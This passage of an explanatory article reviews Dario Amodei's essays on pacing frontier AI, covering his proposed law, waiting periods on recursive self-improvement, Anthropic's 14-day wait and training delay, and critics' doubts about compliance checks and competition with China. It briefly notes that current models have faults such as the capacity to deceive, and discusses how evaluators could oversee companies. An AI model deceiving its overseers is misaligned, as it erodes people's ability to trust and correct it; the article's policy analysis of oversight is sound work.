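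It may also go out of date quickly. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest being Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google's threshold, unlike Anthropic's, has no number that outsiders could dispute, so the company has a lot of freedom to decide when early signs become a substantial acceleration.

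### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work can keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models have enough of the relevant faults for researchers to use the extra time well.

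He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of agreement between rivals are legally difficult.
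3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping restrictions on chip exports.

Demis Hassabis replied that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

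Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more concrete and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A government agency could block either step, as well as a public release. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to be enough to shield companies from liability for harm.

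Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei needs to draw a line somewhere because recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and he doesn't want to ban that.

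Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. Its staff can use a new model for safety research during that time, but not to build a stronger model. The company has also done the following:

- It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.
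- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow.

Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

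### How much time would the waits buy?

A waiting period has more effect as research speeds up. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The table shows the average number of models by which AI research would lag behind the newest one, calculated as the length of the wait divided by the time between models.

| Time between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
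|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 60 days | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

If a new model arrives every four months, a 14-day wait has little effect, because researchers work with the previous model only 12% of the time. If a new model arrived every month, a 90-day wait would keep AI research three models behind and give people three months to study each model before it helped to build another.

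The effect depends on which models count. A company that improves its models in many small steps could argue that none of them is "significantly" better than the last, and so avoid waiting at all. Lifland assumed generously that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. His group's model then gave these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
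|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The model estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would slow progress by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The reason is similar to what OpenAI's pause showed. While one training run waits, researchers keep using existing models to look for better methods, so they can start the run later with more of the work done. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the same group whose model put the chance of Anthropic's present speed-up below 4%.

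Amodei wanted to gain time for security and alignment, and Anthropic can use six weeks for that even if dangerous AI arrives hardly any later. But the delay is "very substantial", as he described it, mainly in its effect on Anthropic's position in the race. The 14-day wait would do more to slow AI down if Anthropic kept to it.

### Could anyone check that companies were complying?

Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but doubts that risk reports would constrain companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that he can't see how to specify a report that a company couldn't game. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI safety law, and kept its own policy alongside it. He adds that the companies aren't giving evaluators an employee's full access, because they have trade secrets to protect.

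Voluntary reports have still been useful. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says he was wrong, because the company disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. METR's review showed the public that the August report understated the acceleration, but this was possible only because Anthropic let METR see the private version. A law could require every company to give such access.

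A waiting period should be easier to check than a risk rating. An evaluator inside the company could see from its records who used the new model in the first 14 days, and for what. Amodei said evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The difficult cases would involve the exemption for safety research. For example, a better way to train a model to report its mistakes honestly could also make the model a better researcher.

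Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has suggested a different measure, how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI wants companies to publish this number and proposed using it to pace progress. A single number would be simple to follow, but a company could stay within a limit on it and still improve its models quickly through later training.

Another objection is that the law would give the regulator too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing these risks is so poor, but he would still rather leave those calls to the government than to companies judging their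 own products.

### Would slowing down just help rivals?

If Anthropic alone waited the 60 to 90 days it recommends before using each new model in research, it could lose much of a lead that is rarely more than a few months. This explains why its own wait is only 14 days. The main argument for a law is that if all American companies had to wait, none would lose ground to another. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the October prospectus, concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators by itself but do the rest only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait goes a little further than that.

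A US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones. He would protect that lead with tighter chip controls, and he argues that it leaves enough time for reasonable precautions. China is unlikely to welcome this approach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

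Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts that China limits how long the United States can wait, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the companies can't do it without an agreement with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

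The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two is enough to solve it, as Amodei hopes, the American lead might be just long enough. If it takes ten years, waits of 60 to 90 days are far too short.

### Does Anthropic gain from the rules it proposes?

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that suit it. Strict rules are cheaper for a company that already follows most of them and can afford many lawyers, so such rules could keep smaller rivals out. Mark Zuckerberg said the companies should police themselves without a cartel. One commentator on X accused Amodei of presenting a missed training deadline as restraint, so that competitors would have to wait for Anthropic to catch up. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believes AI could end humanity.

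The timing of the essays is grounds for suspicion. Anthropic first sold shares 11 days before the second essay. It also kept releasing models after the first essay, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages the company's research products, told CNBC.

But Anthropic has financial reasons not to slow down. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so it has to keep growing quickly. Mowshowitz reports that in its prospectus, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, as the core of its business plan and warns investors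 that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would slow that work.

The October prospectus already gave protecting the weights from theft as the reason for the postponement, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic made up a noble reason for a missed deadline. However, on 30 November Amodei presented the postponement as a new example of caution, though investors could have read about it roughly a month earlier.

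A proposal can be good even if it benefits the company that makes it, so a fairer test is whether Anthropic accepts burdens that its rivals don't. Six weeks and 14 days are real but small burdens, and the company chose both numbers itself. In January it will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training the next model. Its rivals will be a few months away at most, and its policy doesn't require it to wait.
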